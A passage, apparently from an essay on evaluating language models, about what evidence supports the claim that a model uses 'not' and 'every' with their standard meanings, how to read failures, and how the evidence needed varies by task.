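| Swap and new-name tests | "In groups of this size, 'every' covered members whether or not the text named them." | Whether it leaves anything out in much larger or infinite domains |
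| Internal evidence | "In these sentences, changing the recorded truth value of a clause reversed the verdict on its negation, whatever the clause was about." | Whether another account of the computation fits as well, and what counts as true when the facts are unsettled |

These statements hold only if the evaluator has checked that the model's "no" rules something out, tested "every" with both true and false sentences, and confirmed that the mapping behind any internal evidence is simple and works on new kinds of sentence.

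If all five kinds of evidence agree, the evaluator can reasonably write that the model uses "not" and "every" with their standard meanings in the settings tested. The remaining alternatives would be ones that we also set aside for people. "The model understands negation" is riskier, because readers may take it to cover untested settings. An evaluator who uses "understands" should say whether it refers to reasoning, truth conditions or both.

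Bad results need to be interpreted as carefully as good ones. We can report that the model repeated its original answer to 52 per cent of these negated questions. To conclude that it has no concept of negation, we would need evidence that the errors persist in ordinary questions and when the model has time to reason.

The evidence needed also depends on the job. For a model that only checks proofs, the main requirement is a good score on the relevant kinds of inference. Before letting an agent delete files, an evaluator should also know whether it takes "every" to include files that weren't mentioned, what it does when a record is missing, and how often it overlooks "not" in instructions like the ones it will receive.
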